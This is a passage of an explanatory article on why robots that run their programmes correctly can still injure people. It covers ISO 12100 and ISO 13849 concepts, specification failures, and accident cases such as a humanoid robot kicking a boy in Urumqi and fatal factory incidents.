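# Why a robot that follows its programme correctly can still injure people, and how safety engineering deals with it

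## What it means for a robot to work correctly and still injure someone

Robot safety engineering tries to protect people from harm by computer-controlled moving machines. Much of it deals with breakdowns, such as a worn brake or a software error that sends an arm the wrong way. But a robot can also injure someone when every part works and the software runs exactly as written, because nobody allowed for a person standing where the robot was about to move. This problem has become more visible as robots have moved from fenced factory cells to warehouses, pavements and shopping centres, where strangers walk up to them. Safety engineers treat these injuries separately from breakdowns and have their own terms for them. A recent accident at a robot show is a useful way to learn those terms, partly because the facts are less clear-cut than the headlines suggested.

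### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot giving a martial-arts show at the amusement park of the Urumqi Botanical Garden, in China's Xinjiang region, kicked a boy in the stomach. The best account is in 中国新闻周刊 (China News Weekly), whose article *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) covers a run of accidents at robot shows. The robot was doing a spinning kick, the venue had put up no hard barrier, and many children were watching from close by. East Idaho News' *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (2026) describes a video in which the robot throws a few punches, turns in a circle, brings its leg up into the boy, takes a few steps back and stands still. Chinese state media reported that the park paused the show and that the boy had no serious injury. His parents went to the police, according to TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (2026).

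Most outlets identify the machine as a G1, a humanoid robot weighing about 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and made by the Chinese company Unitree. *Incident 1536*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, says only that it was "likely" a G1 and that the exact cause of the kick was not established.

Much of the coverage assumes that the robot worked properly, but the evidence for this is thin. The subheading of *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (Prada, 2026) attributes the phrase "as intended" to unnamed engineers, but the body of the article mentions no engineers. *Robot Kicks Child In Stomach During Demo In China* (da Costa) calls the routine "pre-scripted" and gives no source. *The Moment a Child Approached, a Kick to the Stomach* (Lim, 2026), drawing on the Korean news agency Yonhap, reports that shows with programmed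 moves have become popular in China, which is only indirect evidence about this robot. *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (RT en Español, 2026) reports a conflicting account from the parents, who complained that the robot was not autonomous and that staff were operating it. RT is a Russian state outlet and gives no further detail.

Both accounts may well be true, because a member of staff can press a button to start a stored routine that the robot then runs on its own. Engineers call such a routine a script. Its movements are fixed in advance, and the robot carries them out whatever happens around it unless something interrupts it. Most likely, then, someone started a script by remote control while a boy was in the path of the robot's leg. But if a person was steering the robot move by move, the accident looks more like one in Xiangyang, Hubei province, in November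 2025, when a Unitree robot kicked a girl in the face during a rehearsal at a science museum. Officials told the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 that staff had misjudged the safe distance (*宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应*, 2026). Whether it was running a script or being steered, the robot that hit the boy need not have been broken.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers describe an accident like this with four words that people mix up in everyday speech. ISO 12100, the international standard for assessing the risks of machinery, defines them.

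Harm is physical injury or damage to health, in this case the blow to the boy's abdomen. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the G1's swinging leg is a hazard even in an empty room. A hazardous situation begins when a person is exposed to the hazard. In Urumqi, that happened when the boy came within reach of the leg, moments before the kick landed. Risk combines how likely harm is with how severe it would be.

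Under ISO 12100, the likelihood of harm depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. All three raised that likelihood at the Urumqi show. Children stood close by for the whole performance, the kick was part of the act, and a spinning kick gives a small child very little warning.

The severity of such injuries is harder to estimate. Prada, citing the technology site Futurism, puts the torque of the G1's joints at over 100 newton-metres. Lim puts the force of the kick at about 100 newtons, which appears to be the torque figure with "metres" left out of the unit. A hundred newtons is only about the weight of a ten-kilogram bag, and the effect of a kick depends on how fast the leg moves and how much mass moves with it. Fraunhofer IPA, a German research institute for automation, expects lighter collisions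 with a G1 to cause reversible injuries and warns that larger, heavier humanoids could also cause irreversible ones. It adds in its guide that the part of the body at risk depends on the size of both the robot and the person. In the Xiangyang case, for example, a kick that might have bruised an adult's thigh hit a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth and needed three stitches.

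No venue can reduce the risk to zero. Even with a fence around the stage, the robot could topple over it or a child could climb it. The risk that remains after all protective measures is called the residual risk, and someone has to decide whether it is acceptable.

### Broken, badly specified or not capable enough

None of these four words touches on why the robot did something dangerous. For that, engineers need to know what the robot was supposed to do, and they compare its behaviour with a specification: the requirements, programmes and limits that its makers and users set down for it. Three kinds of cause follow. The last two take their names, more or less, from ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles that also contains methods for finding such causes before anyone gets hurt. (Its own term for a specification failure is "insufficiency of specification".)

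| Cause | Meaning | Robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | The robot departs from its specified behaviour, through a broken part or a software error | A show robot leaves its preset path and walks into the crowd |
| Specification failure | The robot does what was specified, and the specification was wrong or left something out | A show robot runs its kicking routine, which contains no rule about people within reach of its leg |
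| Performance insufficiency | A part works as built, but its capability is too limited for the situation | A delivery robot's camera, in perfect order, cannot pick out a small child in dim light |

In February 2026, 中国新闻周刊 reported, a humanoid robot about 1.6 metres tall left its preset route at a shopping centre in Chengdu and knocked over an elderly spectator, bruising them. *Humanoid Robot Demonstrations in China Lead to Injury and Safety Concerns* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, describes this as a malfunction, but that label is provisional. If the robot's balance control worked as built but could not keep it on course on a polished floor, the cause was a performance insufficiency, not a malfunction.

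People also use "malfunction" for almost any injury by a machine, and accident statistics repeat such labels. OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), a second entry in the monitor, describes a robot whose arm struck a child in the face at a shopping centre. According to the entry, which is AI-generated, the robot failed to detect the child and continued its routine, and the accident showed an "AI malfunction". But if the dance programme never included any detection of people, the robot followed it correctly by continuing, and a technician would find no broken component.

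A specification failure can exist in a robot for months without hurting anybody. If the Urumqi routine was a script, it presumably made no allowance for bystanders at any earlier show either. It led to an injury when a boy leaned in. Engineers call such a circumstance a triggering condition, because it sets off the dangerous behaviour without being a defect in the robot.

### Reliability and safety

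Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has argued for decades that building a machine well does not guarantee that it will be safe. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she argues that reliability and safety are different properties and that neither implies the other. A reliable machine consistently does what its specification calls for, while a safe machine does not cause harm. According to lecture notes for *CSCI 441*, a software engineering course at Fort Hays State University, a safe system cannot cause damage "irrespective of whether or not it conforms to its specification".

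Leveson's book describes an accident at a chemical plant where a computer controlled the valves that let catalyst into a reactor and cooling water into its condenser. The plant's designers had told the programmers that if anything went wrong, the computer should leave all the controls as they were and sound an alarm. When a signal came in that a gearbox was low on oil, the computer sounded the alarm and froze the controls. It had just added the catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low, the reactor overheated, and its contents escaped into the air. The software had met its requirements, but whoever wrote them had not thought about a warning arriving at that moment.

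A machine's safe state is the condition its control system brings it to when it detects danger. For most machines, that is standstill without power, so people who would have a robot freeze and sound an alarm, as many would, are usually right. A gripper that has just closed on someone's hand is an exception, because stopping can leave the hand trapped.

Leveson gives a historical explanation for why engineers came to confuse the two properties. She told MIT News that engineers could exhaustively test the simpler electromechanical systems of the past and remove the design errors before anyone used them. After that, only component failures, including operator error, could cause accidents, so better components meant fewer accidents. This is no longer true with software, because nobody can test all the states of a large programme. More and more accidents now come from "unsafe interactions among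 components that have not failed".

The reverse case, a system that is unreliable but safe, is common. A robot vacuum cleaner that keeps stopping for obstacles that are not there does its job badly but hurts nobody. Leveson gives the example of a human operator who departs from the written procedure. The operator is, strictly speaking, unreliable, but sometimes prevents an accident this way because the procedure was wrong for the circumstances.

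The two properties can conflict. The builder of a show robot wants it to finish its routine despite a shove or an uneven floor. Every improvement of that kind makes the robot a more reliable performer, but may also make it harder to interrupt. In the Shaanxi accident, according to da Costa, the robot continued its sequence even after its handlers had stepped in. The source is weak, but one would expect this behaviour from a machine whose designers prioritised finishing the routine.

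Sources disagree about whether safety requires reliability. The Fort Hays State University notes, which follow a standard textbook by the software engineer Ian Sommerville, describe reliability as necessary but not sufficient for safety. Leveson denies that it is necessary. Much of the disagreement disappears once we specify which part of the robot has to be reliable. Nobody is hurt if the robot's dancing is unreliable, but any brake or sensor it depends on to keep it away from people needs to work nearly every time.

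### What a performance level grades

Parts of that kind carry out safety functions, which are functions whose loss would raise the risk of injury, such as stopping an arm when somebody opens the gate to its cell. A stop that a safety function triggers automatically is called a protective stop, whereas an emergency stop requires a person to notice the danger and press a button. At a show where a robot performs spinning kicks, few operators could see a child lean in, understand what was about to happen and press the button before the leg came round.

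Another international standard, ISO 13849-1, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. The grade, called the performance level (PL), runs from a (lowest) to e (highest). Designers first work out which level they need based on how bad the injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. Then they show that the hardware and software reach that level. The evidence includes failure data for the components, whether a second channel takes over when one fails, how many of its own faults the system detects, and whether a single event could disable both channels.

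Each level corresponds to a range for the probability of a dangerous failure in any one hour. The range is 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 at PL a, and 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million at PL d. At PL e, the probabilities are ten times lower than at PL d. If 1,000 robots run day and night for a year, they operate for 8.76 million hours in total. The owner should expect about one to nine dangerous failures in that year if each robot has a PL d safety function, and fewer than one if each has a PL e safety function.

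These numbers are demanding, but the letter grades only how reliably the safety function does its job when called on, not whether that job is enough to keep people safe. Suppose a factory protects a robot cell with a light curtain, a row of infrared beams that stops the arm when something breaks one of them. The curtain reaches PL e, and it keeps that grade wherever it is installed. If it covers only the front of the cell and people can walk in from the side, they can reach the moving arm without triggering a stop. A curtain at the front can also be too close to the arm. The separation distance is the least distance from a person at which the robot must begin to react so that the danger ends before they reach it. If the curtain is inside that distance, it triggers the stop correctly but too late.

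The standard also requires designers to write down what each safety function must do and to validate the result. A designer who does this carefully will probably notice the open side of the cell, but only by thinking about how people move around the machine, because the calculation will not show it.

A performance level therefore measures how unlikely a safety function is to malfunction. A PL e emergency stop would have made the Urumqi robot very likely to stop if someone pressed the button, but it would have done little to protect the boy.

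### Is a bad specification a fault?

So far the line between a malfunction and a specification failure has looked clean. Two objections blur it, from opposite sides.

One objection to the term "specification failure" is that it explains nothing, because it could apply to any accident. Anyone can find a missing requirement afterwards. If a robot kicks a boy, they can say the specification should have prohibited kicking boys, and if a brake snaps, they can say it should have required a stronger brake.

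The objection fails because "never injure anyone" is a goal rather than a requirement, and nobody can build or test a robot against it until someone turns it into statements about distances, speeds and people. A specification failure is the absence of a particular statement of this kind that someone could have written beforehand. In Urumqi, the missing statement is easy to identify because others in the same trade had already written it. A park manager whom 中国新闻周刊 interviewed under the pseudonym Huang Nan forbids large, fast movements while robots interact with children, assigns an operator and a safety officer to every show, and has staff clear people away before any big move. A child who comes too close to a kicking robot is a clear example of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is behaviour the designer did not intend but could have predicted from what people ordinarily do.

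An injury belongs in this category only if the person would still have been hurt had every part behaved exactly as specified. That rules out the Chengdu injury, if the reports are right, because a robot that kept to its path would not have reached the crowd. A barrier would have helped there too, so the show's planning also had a gap, but the injury would not have happened without the malfunction. The Urumqi injury does belong in the category if the robot was running a script.

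The other objection comes from research on dependable computing, which would count specification failures as faults. The field's standard reference, *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Algirdas Avizienis, Jean-Claude Laprie, Brian Randell and Carl Landwehr, 2004), defines a failure as a departure from correct service, and correct service as whatever fulfils the system's intended function. The written specification only describes that function and may describe it badly. A system can therefore fail by not complying with its specification or by complying with one that describes its intended function badly. A fault is whatever people judge to have caused the failure, which can include a mistake in the specification. By these definitions, the claim that the Urumqi robot worked correctly is false.

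The two sides disagree less than it seems, because they are judging the robot by different standards. At least three could apply in the Urumqi case. The first is the stored routine, a list of joint positions over time. If the robot followed the list, it did not malfunction by this standard. The second is the manufacturer's guidance. In its brochure for the G1, Unitree (2025) asks users to keep "a sufficient safe distance", and by that standard the robot was fine and the venue was at fault. (The brochure gives no figure, and it describes the distance as between "the humanoid robot and the humanoid robot", where one "robot" is presumably a slip for a person.) The third is what the park's visitors could reasonably expect, which was to watch the show without being kicked. By that standard the whole arrangement of robot, stage and staff failed, and Avizienis and his co-authors would look for the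 fault in how people had planned it.

All three verdicts can be true at once. They cause confusion when someone gives one without naming the standard behind it, as when "engineers say" that a robot functioned as intended without specifying whose intention they mean. If the programmer wanted a clean spinning kick and the robot performed one, it functioned as the programmer intended, even if the kick injured someone.

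The standard used to judge whether a robot worked correctly can also shift who is blamed for an injury, and vague guidance makes this easy. Unitree's rule for its robot dogs is more definite than its guidance for the G1. It tells buyers not to use the dogs around children, or in crowds with less than a metre between people. A venue can check whether it follows that rule, but it can't check whether it meets the word "sufficient" in the G1 guidance. Huang told the magazine that operators do not know what would count as compliant, and that nobody has settled how far from a robot a child should stand. When guidance is this vague, a manufacturer has a weak defence in saying that the user departed from the specification.

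The most useful way to sort accidents is to compare what the robot did with its specification as written before the accident, because this shows people what to fix. If the robot malfunctioned, the specification was adequate, and engineers have to make the robot meet it again by replacing the part or correcting the code. Duplication also helps, since a second brake can hold when the first one fails. If the specification was at fault, neither repair nor duplication helps. A new leg motor will deliver the same kick, and two controllers running the same script will both command it. Engineers have to change what the robot is supposed to do, or where people can stand while it does it. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a 2026 paper that builds on Leveson's work, therefore favours removing hazards by means other than redundancy, such as interlocks (devices that block a dangerous action until a condition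 is met) and simpler designs. The dependability researchers make much the same practical distinction, pointing out that identical spare copies guard against hardware that breaks in service but do little against a design mistake that every copy shares.

The distinction also determines how many other robots are dangerous. A worn joint endangers the people around one machine, while a routine that ignores bystanders endangers the audience at every venue that has loaded it, even where no accident has happened yet.

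Some remedies work whatever the cause. A solid barrier beyond the reach of the G1's leg would very probably have prevented the boy's injury in Urumqi, whether the robot's movement came from a script, a remote control or a software error. A park that needs to reopen quickly can install one without waiting for the investigation. The manufacturer also has to find the cause, so that it knows whether to repair one robot or rewrite the routine for all of them.

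## Deciding whether an accident was a malfunction

To find the cause of a robot accident, an investigator has to establish what command the robot received, whether it carried that command out, and what it sensed. The investigator also has to establish what the robot's specification required when a person was in that place, and whether a safeguard was missing, bypassed or never required.

It helps to take them in that order. People who arrive at the scene tend to start at the end, because a missing fence is easier to see than a stored programme, and they tend to stop once they have found something wrong. But a robot without a fence can also have a failing brake, which will go unrepaired if nobody checks it and the owner only adds a fence.

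Whether an accident was a malfunction depends on the movement that hit the person. Many victims were near the robot only because something else had already gone wrong, such as a jam or a dirty sensor. For example, an arm might restart exactly as programmed and strike a worker who has just cleared a jam. The worker was there because of the jam, but the restart caused the injury. An investigator who classified accidents by the earlier fault would count nearly every death during a repair as a malfunction.

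### From answers to causes

| Question | Answers, and the cause they point to | Records that settle it |
|---|---|---|
| What command did the robot receive? | None from any person, programme or other machine, yet it moved: malfunction | The programme loaded that day, the operating mode, the log of start signals and their senders |
| Did it carry the command out? | No, it left the commanded path: malfunction, or performance insufficiency if intact parts could not hold the path | Commanded and measured joint positions, alarm history, brake and motor tests |
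| What did it sense? | A broken sensor missed the person: malfunction. An intact sensor could not pick the person out: performance insufficiency | Sensor signals with times, raw images or scans |
| What did the specification require with a person there? | A stop, which intact equipment would have made: malfunction. Nothing, or the wrong thing: specification failure | Written requirements, risk assessment, manual |
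| Was a safeguard missing, bypassed or never required? | Required, but missing or bypassed: defeated safeguard. Never required: specification failure | Photographs of the site, wiring, settings of the safety controller, records of changes |

A defeated safeguard is a protective measure that the specification required but somebody bypassed, removed or never fitted. It needs its own label because the specification was adequate and no part broke. The remedy is to restore or install the safeguard and find out why it was not in use.

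BG ETEM, a German accident insurer, describes an accident that is easy to mistake for a robot malfunction. A worker had just cleared a fault in a machine when the robot inside it began to move by itself, although the guard door was open, and hit him on the head. The manufacturer had bridged the safety circuits during commissioning so that it could make changes to the machine. Nobody ran a functional test afterwards, and the bridges stayed in a terminal strip. A fault still stopped the machine, but no safety function kept it stopped. The evidence was in the wiring, so the robot's own log may well have looked normal.

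Some accidents involve a missing safeguard. In January 2025 a robot arm at a food-packaging firm in Queensland reactivated, knocked a worker over and pressed down on them, breaking three ribs. The firm pleaded guilty to breaching its safety duty, and a court sentenced it in July 2026. The summary by the state's Office of the Work Health and Safety Prosecutor points to a lack of isolation, which means cutting a machine's power and keeping it off. Isolation, like a solid barrier, would have protected the worker whatever made the arm move.

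A robot on a production line may take its start signal from an operator, from the next machine along, or from a sensor that the victim sets off. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, mentions a worker who was struck and killed by a robotic platform after someone accidentally tripped a light sensor. The sensor and the platform may both have worked correctly. In the Urumqi case, the source of the command is disputed.

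Establishing what the robot sensed takes the most data, and factory robots usually store very little of it. After the 2018 Uber crash in Arizona, investigators could reconstruct what the automated car had registered in the seconds before it hit a pedestrian because the car had recorded it. Many industrial controllers keep a list of alarms and mode changes but no continuous record of joint positions or sensor signals. The list often has a limited length, so new entries replace old ones. Someone who switches the robot back on to see whether it repeats the movement puts another person at risk and may erase the only evidence. The controller's memory should be copied before anyone repairs or restarts anything.

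The clocks in a security camera and a robot controller can easily differ by several seconds, and a difference of one second is enough to reverse the apparent order of events. If the gate opened before the arm started, the interlock failed or somebody had bypassed it. If the arm was already moving when the gate opened, the interlock may have worked but stopped the arm too late. Investigators can align the two clocks using an event that appears in both records, such as the arm setting down a part.

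### The forklift that went back to work

All five questions can be applied to an accident at a water-bottling plant in Washington State in December 2015. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) describes it. (FACE stands for Fatality Assessment and Control Evaluation, a US programme that investigates deaths at work to prevent others.) The report's data are preliminary and nobody saw the accident, so part of what follows is the investigators' reconstruction.

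The plant moved pallets with laser-guided driverless forklifts. When a forklift's safety sensors detected an obstacle, the vehicle stopped and sounded an alarm until a worker removed the obstacle. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off the pallets and stuck to the forks, and employees said they often set off the alarms. The manufacturer's manual told workers to trigger an emergency stop before removing an obstacle, after which someone had to reset the vehicle by hand. If workers did not trigger the emergency stop, the forklift resumed its task as soon as the obstacle was gone.

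The investigators believe that a 45-year-old dock coordinator answered an alarm and reached under the raised forks for a strip of plastic without triggering the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling outside the sensors' field. When he pulled the plastic away, the forks came down and crushed him against the vehicle's wheel cover.

The forklift was commanded to resume its task once the way was clear, and it did. Its sensors correctly detected the plastic and then its absence. They did not detect the man, who was under the forks, but they were meant to monitor the vehicle's path. So far, nothing points to a malfunction.

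The fourth question is harder because the specification did cover a person in that place. The manual required an emergency stop, and signs on the vehicle warned people not to stand beneath the raised forks. State rules also forbid employers to let anyone under them. On this reading, the safeguard existed and the victim bypassed it. The FACE investigators' recommendations fit that reading. They recommended putting the manufacturer's requirements into the company's written procedures, training workers, and checking that they comply.

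But the vehicle's logic contained no such requirement. It allowed the vehicle to move when an obstacle disappeared, although at this plant obstacles often disappeared because a person had just reached in and removed them. The manual also required workers to use the emergency stop routinely, every time a strip of plastic came loose. Someone was bound to forget or skip this step, which makes this a clear case of reasonably foreseeable misuse. The accident is therefore better classified as a specification failure, with the strip of plastic as the triggering condition. If the vehicle had required a manual reset after every obstacle, the man would very probably have lived.

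Designers might not want a vehicle to wait for a reset each time somebody walks past, because it would spend much of its day standing still. But they could have limited the delays, for instance by requiring a reset only when the forks were up. That change would have protected people at every site with the same model, whereas training protects people only at the plant that provides it.

### Did the Korean robot take a man for a box?

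On 7 November 2023 a robot that lifted boxes of peppers onto pallets killed a man in his forties at a vegetable-packing plant in Goseong, South Korea. He worked for a company that installs such robots. Within a day, the Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023), citing the Yonhap news agency, reported that the machine had apparently failed to distinguish him from the boxes. The Asia Business Daily ran the headline *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, and The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death* reported that the robot had "allegedly malfunctioned".

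The police soon gave a different account. CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023) quotes an unnamed police official, who said the robot's sensors were designed to identify boxes. Security footage indicated that the man had approached the robot with a box in his hands, which probably triggered it, he said. He added that this was "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box", because the machine wasn't sophisticated enough.

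If he is right, the sensor correctly detected a box in front of it, and the arm went to pick the box up, as commanded. A robot can confuse a person with a box only if it has some way of telling them apart, and nothing in the police account suggests that this one did. It was apparently never meant to recognise people, so the early headlines were wrong to describe a performance insufficiency.

That leaves the specification and the safeguards, and the public record contains little about either. Packing plants normally keep people away from a robot like this while it is powered, but the man was there to check whether it worked properly, and testing a sensor usually requires power. His death resulted from either a specification failure or a defeated safeguard, depending on whether the robot had a slow test mode, whether he was using it, and whether the arm could reach him at full speed during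 the check.

Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* (Associated Press) that police said early evidence pointed more to human error than to problems with the machine. They were still investigating possible technical defects, so they had not ruled out a malfunction. It would have been a malfunction if, for example, the worker had selected a mode in which the arm should have ignored its sensor, but the arm responded to it anyway. The mode selector's log would show which mode he had selected.

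### Volkswagen and Wanda Holbrook

A death at Volkswagen's Baunatal plant in Germany at the end of June 2015 attracted even more attention, though much less is known about it. The victim, aged 21 or 22, worked for a contractor that was setting up a robot for a new electric-motor line. When the robot started up, it grabbed him and pushed him against a metal slab, according to The Local's *Assembly robot crushes worker at Volkswagen* (2015). He was inside the safety cage, and a colleague outside it was unhurt.

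Volkswagen said almost at once that the robot had no technical defect, according to *Robot Kills Technician At German VW Plant* (2015) on the trade site Manufacturing.net. DW's *Volkswagen* (2015) reports that a spokesman blamed probable human error. Even if both statements are true, they leave out what gave the robot the command to start. The colleague might have started it from outside, the victim might have started it himself, or a signal from another part of the half-built line might have started it. These possibilities call for different remedies, and at least two of them could be called "human error".

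Installers often have to work inside the cage, so the specification for installing a robot has to cover a person standing there. Industrial robots usually have a slow manual mode for this work, and the arm moves only while someone holds down a switch. If the robot was in automatic mode with a man inside the cage, either somebody had bypassed a safeguard or the installation plan never required one.

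Volkswagen also had a stake in the findings and was speaking within days of the death. Johnson (2015), writing for NBC News, reported that prosecutors were investigating, and the German trade paper Automobilwoche later quoted a company spokesman as saying that the authorities were still looking for the cause. CDC's *A Robot May Not Injure a Worker*, a blog post by three US government safety specialists, said it was unclear whether engineering or human error was responsible. On this evidence, a malfunction looks unlikely, but the cause could be either a specification failure or a defeated safeguard.

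Wanda Holbrook's death is the one that could most plausibly be called a malfunction. In July 2015, a robot crushed the maintenance technician's head while she was working on the production line at a car-parts factory in Ionia, Michigan. Her husband's lawsuit alleged that the robot had entered her section of the line from a neighbouring one, which it should never have done, and had tried to load a part into a fixture that already held one.

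If the robot's programme confined it to its own section, it departed from its specification when it crossed over, and the cause was a malfunction. But robots on such lines often hand parts from one section to the next, so the programme may well have sent the arm across whenever it received a signal that the fixture was empty. In that case the robot was following its programme, and an investigator would have to ask why the signal was wrong. The cause could still be a malfunction, this time of a sensor. The investigator would also have to ask why a person's presence in one section did not stop a robot that could reach into it from the next. The likely answer is a specification failure or a defeated safeguard.

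The phrase "should never have entered" fits all of these possibilities, because it does not specify whether the movement went against the programme, the line's safety design or common sense. A lawsuit also gives only one side's account. The stored programme and the state of the fixture's sensor at the time would be far better evidence than the complaint's wording.

### What the accident counts contain

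Single cases often remain undecided, so a comparison of malfunctions with other causes across many accidents would help. Several teams have counted robot accidents, but none of their counts allow this comparison.

Larry Layne of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) searched the short narratives in the national census of fatal work injuries for words such as "robot" and "driverless", then read the matches to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017. In 32 of them, or 78%, the robot struck the victim while moving under its own power. Twenty-four narratives mentioned maintenance, and 17 of those described what kind. In 12 of the 17, the worker was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

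The 78% does not separate accidents in which the robot worked correctly from those in which it ran out of control, because an arm moves under its own power whether it is following its programme or has a software error. Layne also warns that his breakdowns are lower bounds, because he could count only what someone had written down. Maintenance appears in 42% of the narratives up to 2004 and in 73% of the later ones. The work may have changed, but the census also allowed longer narratives from 2011.

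Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024), in *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, identified 77 robot-related accidents in the severe injury reports of the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) for 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots accounted for 54, and the main injuries were amputated fingers and fractures of the head and torso. The other 23 involved mobile robots and mostly caused leg and foot fractures. The researchers examined the report narratives for tasks, triggers and contributing factors, and called for narratives with more structure and detail.

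*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent count, with 1,076 claims. Most were minor, and 85% involved no more than a week off work. Many had nothing to do with a robot's movements. A fifth were strains and similar injuries, for example from lifting robot parts. Each claim came with only one to three sentences of description. In 33% of the claims, reviewers could not tell whether the robot had power, and in 55% they could not tell whether it was in a cage.

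One of their examples shows how much such coding leaves out. A worker reached under an automated vehicle for a safety switch, and a wheel ran over his hand. The reviewers coded the vehicle as mobile, autonomous, uncaged and powered. All four are correct, but none helps explain why the wheel moved.

Lee, Shin and Lim (2021), in *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, come closest to classifying accidents by cause. They used government statistics and investigation reports to assign a direct cause to each of 369 Korean accidents from 2009 to 2019. They attributed 237 (64%) to unsafe behaviour and 132 to unsafe conditions.

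| Study | Records | Cases | How it treats malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US census of fatal work injuries, 1992–2017 | 41 deaths | No code |
| Sanders and colleagues | US severe injury reports, 2015–2022 | 77 accidents | Looks for mechanisms in free text |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims, 2001–2020 | 1,076 claims | No code |
| Lee and colleagues | Korean statistics and investigation reports, 2009–2019 | 369 accidents | Mixed with human error |

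The Korean figures include malfunctions, but these can't be separated from other causes. Under unsafe conditions, 35 accidents are classed as "maloperation", which the paper elsewhere describes as maloperation by workers or malfunction of robots. Another 26 are classed as "faulty correction and breakdown/failure", which combines broken parts with faulty repairs. If all 61 were malfunctions, they would make up 17% of all the accidents. The true share could be higher, because the three unsafe conditions that the paper names leave 42 of the 132 accidents in that category unexplained, and some accidents that the researchers put under unsafe behaviour may have happened when a worker approached a robot that then moved because of a fault.

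Official registers also lack the information needed to tell whether a robot malfunctioned. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "robot" include a February 2024 entry headed "Employee Dies From Chest Injuries When Crushed By Robot Arm", which describes the injury but not its cause. The results also include an employee who died of natural causes, so not every entry is a robot accident. In Japan, the Shizuoka Labour Bureau lists an agency worker who leaned in between a transfer robot and a welding jig to check the equipment in June 2025, and died of the injuries the following January. The bureau files the death under "caught in or between" and "industrial robot". *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019) criticises US injury data for having no standard codes for robots and no detailed information on how the accidents happened.

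The counts also cover only people at work, so a child injured at a robot show would appear in none of them. They are also poor evidence of whether robots are getting safer. Robot-related claims in Ohio fell by 51% over the twenty years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. But the researchers had no reliable employee numbers to calculate a rate, and their data leave out most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

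An older British study did sort accidents by where the mistake arose. *Out of control* (2003), a booklet from the Health and Safety Executive, examines failures in many kinds of industrial control system. Safety engineers often quote its finding that inadequate specification was the main cause of 15 of 34 incidents (44%). This is good evidence that specification failures are common in automated machinery and that investigators can classify accidents this way if they set out to, but it is weak evidence about robots. The analysis dates from 1995 and covers few incidents. Even if they had been a random sample, the true share caused mainly by inadequate specification could be anywhere from about 29% to 61%.

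### Whose behaviour was unsafe?

The Korean figures, which cover 237 accidents, are the ones most likely to be cited as evidence that workers cause two-thirds of robot accidents. That reading has some support. In 148 of the accidents, the direct cause was that somebody had gone to a dangerous place or part. Many of the accidents during operation happened while a worker was removing a foreign object without properly stopping the robot. A worker who cuts the power first is safe from nearly any programmed movement. Layne also concludes that employers can best prevent accidents with traditional robots by enforcing the guarded area, and by shutting off and locking out the power during non-routine work.

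The first objection to it is that the researchers assigned each accident only one direct cause, either a behaviour or a condition. When a worker walks up to an unfenced robot, both are present, and the researchers had to pick one. Whoever fills in the original accident report can see that the worker was in the wrong place, but it takes far more effort to find out that the robot had no fence because no one had thought it needed one.

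The paper contains evidence that the workplace can put people in danger. Lee and colleagues examined three risk assessments at Korean electronics manufacturers. In two of them, people wearing helmets and goggles loaded and unloaded parts less than two metres from a robot, with no barrier in between. If the robot hit one of these workers, "access to dangerous places" would be an odd label for the accident, because the job required the worker to stand there. The paper also links repetitive work and tight deadlines to workers' decisions to fix errors without completely stopping the robot. Lee and colleagues conclude that risk assessments should cover operators' psychology more fully, but the same evidence could equally support making the robots easier to stop and restart.

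Each reading is probably right about some of the 237 accidents, but the published figures do not show how many. Investigators can find out which reading fits a particular accident by looking at what other workers do. If one person reached into a live machine and everyone else shuts it down first, the behaviour was unusual, and training or supervision may be the answer. If the whole shift reaches in because the machine jams twenty times a day and a shutdown takes ten minutes, a designer could have predicted the accident, and retraining the workers will not prevent the next one. Investigators can usually learn what workers do by watching the next few jams, provided that somebody has made the machine safe to watch.

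## Finding the hazards that no fault causes

Designers have to find the gaps in a specification before anyone gets hurt, so unlike investigators, they have no injury, broken part or witness to work back from. They usually start with the risk assessment in ISO 12100, the machinery standard that also defines hazard, harm and risk. The standard sets out the steps in order, but designers still have to think of the hazards themselves, and at that step they can easily overlook those posed by a robot that is working correctly.

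### Risk assessment under ISO 12100

Assessors first set the machine's limits: what it is for, who will use it, who else may be nearby, how much room its movements need and how long its parts should last. Next they list the tasks people will do with it or near it, from installation to scrapping, and add reasonably foreseeable misuse. They identify the hazards in each task, estimate the risk from the likelihood and severity of harm, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they reduce it and repeat the assessment, since a protective measure can create new hazards, such as a fence that can shut a technician in with the robot.

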